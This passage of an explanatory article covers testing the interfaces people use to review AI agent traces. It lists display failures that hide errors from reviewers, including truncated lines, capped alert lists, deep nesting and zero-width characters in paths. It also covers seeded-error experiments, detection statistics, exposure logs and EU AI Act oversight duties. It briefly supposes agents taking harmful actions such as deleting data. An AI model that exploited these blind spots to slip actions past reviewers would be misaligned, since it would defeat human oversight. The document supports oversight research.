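| One line of 100,000 characters, with a code in every block of 10 | The layout cuts the line without a marker, or the line fills 1,000 rows of a 100-column window |
| 5,000 alerts, with the only severe one at position 4,871 | The list stops at 1,000, and so does its counter |
| Data nested 40 levels deep, with a deletion at the bottom | At four spaces per level, everything from level 25 down starts beyond the edge of a 100-column window |
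| Two file paths that differ by three zero-width spaces | The paths look identical |
| 1,200 lines, of which a tool passes on 1,000 | The viewer reports a total of 1,000 |

Five inputs at four window sizes make 20 screens, few enough to test after every change to the software. The smallest sizes matter even if every reviewer has a large monitor, because doubling the text size halves both the columns and the rows. A window of 100 by 50 characters then holds only 50 by 25, a quarter as much text.

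Faults often occur close to a limit, so the tester should add inputs just below, at and just above each limit, and some between neighbouring limits. If the unconfirmed report about Cursor's command-line agent is right, outputs of 10,000 and 50,000 characters would both have passed, and only an output between 20,000 and 40,000 characters would have exposed the loss. The tester should also check each trace twice, during the run and after it ends, because Cursor's filenames disappeared only once a step had finished.

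A display can have correct counts and still not be useful, so testers can also check that every severe alert has a row on the first screen and that every visible path appears in full. To test a model-written summary, they can plant a deletion step in a trace and check that it appears either in the summary or in the list of steps the summary doesn't cover.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

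Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, propose a more demanding kind of test. Overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. The paper doesn't report such a test, so the design below rests on general experimental practice.

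The tester prepares traces with seeded errors. Real errors from past runs are best, because a builder who invents errors tends to think of those the interface already displays well. An expert with the full record and plenty of time should first confirm that each error can be found. If the expert can't find an error, a reviewer's failure to find it is weak evidence about the interface.

The tester then makes three versions of each trace, with the error on the first screen in one, behind a marker in another, and at least three screenfuls down in the last. Nothing else should differ, and when the error is out of view, nothing on screen should hint at it. For example, a folded test failure isn't hidden if the agent's final answer mentions it.

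Each reviewer sees an error only once, so groups of reviewers get different versions:

| | Errors 1–4 | Errors 5–8 | Errors 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | In view | Folded | Three screens down |
| Group B | Folded | Three screens down | In view |
| Group C | Three screens down | In view | Folded |

With equal groups, an unusually easy error raises detection rates equally at all three positions. If reviewers miss errors even on the first screen, hidden content is not the main problem.

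The test also needs traces without errors. A reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

detection rate = seeded errors found ÷ seeded errors in the test

false alarm rate = clean traces rejected ÷ clean traces in the test

An error should count as found only if the reviewer points to it, since she may reject a bad trace for an irrelevant reason.

Suppose reviewers find 70 percent of the errors with design A and reject 30 percent of the clean traces. With design B, they find 50 percent and reject 10 percent. Design A looks better, but its users may simply reject more readily. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory has a measure that separates these explanations:

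d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations.

design A: 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05

design B: 0 − (−1.282) = 1.28

Reviewers were better at distinguishing bad traces from clean ones with design B than with design A, but they caught fewer of the bad ones. A builder worried about deleted databases might still prefer A for its higher detection rate, or keep B and ask reviewers to reject traces more readily.

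Testers should average review time separately for errors found, errors missed and clean traces. If a design reveals only the easy errors, its average time per error found will be misleadingly low because nobody found the hard ones. Reviewers should also rate their confidence before they learn the right answer. High confidence from a reviewer who missed an error is a bad sign, because someone who feels sure has no reason to ask a colleague.

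Half of the traces in such a test may contain errors, compared with perhaps one in 100 at work, and people who expect errors may look harder. The test is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how often reviewers will catch errors in ordinary use. An organisation can get closer to ordinary use by planting a few errors in the live queue. If ten reviewers each handle 200 items a day and one item in 100 contains a planted error, they will judge 20 planted errors a day. Reviewers should know about the practice, approving a planted action must not carry it out, and the software has to keep planted items out of incident counts and training data.

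### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose reviewers really find 50 percent of errors with one design and 70 percent with another. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference, called the power of the test, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive if the designs are equally good. For two separate groups, the number of judgements needed per design is:

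n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.70 − 0.50)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power, and 0.60 is the average of the two detection rates. Distinguishing a 50 percent detection rate from a 60 percent one would take about 390 judgements per design, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

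The 93 judgements per design include only traces that contain an error. Adding an equal number of clean traces brings the total to 186 per design. Comparing the designs separately for errors that are in view, folded or further down takes 93 judgements for each position, or 279 per design before adding clean traces.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent, and ten judgements by one person are not. A careful reviewer will find most of the errors and a tired one will miss most of them, so the tenth result adds less information than the first. The usual correction multiplies the total by:

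1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. If ρ is 0.2, an assumption that a pilot test should check, the numbers per design are:

| Judgements per reviewer | Multiplier | Judgements needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 93 | 93 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 168 | 34 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 261 | 27 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 447 | 23 |

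If each person judges ten errors, the test needs 27 people, but a tester who ignored the correlation would recruit only ten. Adding more traces per person soon stops helping, because the test needs at least 93 × 0.2, or about 19, reviewers however many traces each one judges.

If every reviewer uses both designs, differences between people largely cancel out, so fewer reviewers may be enough. Half should start with each design, and each reviewer should see different traces in the two designs so that nobody sees the same error twice. The test should also include a variety of errors, because even 100 reviewers who all judge the same three errors provide good evidence about those three but little about others.

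Most studies of trace layouts have been much smaller. The controlled comparison of two Magentic-UI layouts had 24 judgements of wrong answers per layout. If those judgements were independent, the study would have had 80 percent power only if detection rose from 50 percent to about 87 percent. The study found no difference in detection, but this is weak evidence that the layouts were equally good.

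### What was on the screen

An exposure log helps explain why reviewers missed an error, which a detection rate doesn't do. It records what was on the screen before each decision: the window size, the visible lines, the markers the reviewer opened and the time of each change.

Suppose reviewers make 100 judgements of traces with a folded error. They open the fold in 50 of them and find the error in 40 of those 50, and nobody finds it without opening the fold:

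detection rate = share opened × share found after opening = 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

Of the 60 misses, 50 happened because the reviewer never opened the fold. A more informative marker might prevent some of these. In the other ten, the reviewer opened the fold and still missed the error, so the builder should look at how the opened text displays it. The 80 percent catch rate among reviewers who opened the fold would probably fall if everyone opened it, because those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

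The log proves that the interface displayed a line for a certain time, but not that anyone read it. The reviewer may have been on the phone, or another window may have covered the text.

The log is more useful as evidence that a reviewer did not read something. If a line never appeared, she can't have read it in that interface, though she may have opened the file in another program. The time a screen was open also limits how much she could have read. At an assumed 240 words a minute, a 400-word screen takes 100 seconds to read, so a reviewer who had it open for six seconds could have read about 24 words, or skimmed for something that stood out.

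A log of what the interface displayed can protect reviewers. If someone blames a reviewer for approving a deletion, the log can show that the interface cut the command without a marker. But the log also records how she works minute by minute, including her pace and breaks. Managers could use it to rank people by speed, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can undermine oversight. Reviewers who know that the log counts displayed lines may also scroll to the bottom of every trace just to leave a good record.

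Screenshots make the privacy problem worse because they also copy any customer data in the trace. An organisation can instead store line numbers and a fingerprint of the text, allow access to the log only for investigations, and delete it after a fixed period. To reconstruct the screen later, the organisation also has to keep the trace and the version of the interface that displayed it.

### Written guidelines and wider measures

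Experiments with dozens of reviewers are expensive, and a specialist with a list of written criteria can find some faults in minutes, such as a marker with no count. The NRC gives every guideline for control room displays a number, a title, a criterion and a code for its source document, and often adds examples or exceptions. Under guideline 1.1-1, for instance, screen areas should follow a standard arrangement from one display to the next.

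Agency staff compare the actual interface with each criterion. They can also review a developer's style guide, which can reveal problems before anyone builds the display. Staff may accept a mismatch under the agency's review procedures. If no guideline covers a new kind of display, they use general principles, which also help them judge how much a mismatch matters. Where there is too little research to support a detailed guideline, they can consider the design case by case.

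The builder of a trace viewer could document each test with a criterion, the reason for it, the result at each window size, and an explanation of any exception. The criterion might be "every omission marker gives the number of hidden lines".

An interface can meet every item on a checklist while its users still miss errors. Having a stop button, for example, doesn't show that anyone would press it in time. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists where they give a clear result and adding tests with people where they don't. They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. A builder can guard against this by choosing a pass mark before the test, such as finding at least 70 percent of errors in folded text and rejecting no more than 10 percent of clean traces.

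Detection is only part of what oversight is for. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a week-long seminar in 2025 where a working group proposed measures at several levels. The examples in the last column are illustrations for a trace viewer:

| Level | Proposed measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Reviewer hours per serious error found |
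| Oversight staff | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental effort | Score on questions about the agent's known limits |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Harmful actions per 10,000, with and without review |
| Support technology | Interpretability, detection, predictive performance | Detection rate for folded errors |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, coverage, agreement with protocols | Minutes from alert to stopped run |

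Comparing harm with and without oversight comes closest to what a company wants to know. A better interface may raise detection without reducing harm if the agent finishes before the reviewer can stop it. But harmful actions are rare, so this comparison needs far more data than a test with seeded errors, and running a dangerous system without oversight is hard to justify outside a simulation. The seminar report sets no thresholds for these measures. Participants planned a software toolkit for testing oversight.

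### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention the interface directly. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

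- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

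Article 14 has no rules about omission markers, window sizes or detection rates. An interface that cut outputs without telling reviewers would be hard to reconcile with the article's duties on monitoring and interpretation, but that is an inference from general wording. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that fixes a company's billing program.

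*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A warning about over-reliance may make a reviewer more cautious, but it can't help her find a failure in content that the interface cut without marking the cut.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.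 If public authorities are the intended users of such a system, its providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Technical standards are supposed to turn this general wording into requirements a builder can follow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, so the authorities must prove otherwise. The presumption begins only after the Commission reviews the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

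As of early October 2026, the harmonised standard on human oversight existed only as a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on August 7 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by October 7. The contents list includes clauses on reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts, overload and testing for automation bias. ISO and IEC have also drafted an international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but the Commission cautions that international standards don't always match the Act's requirements. A builder can use either draft to plan tests, but following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance.
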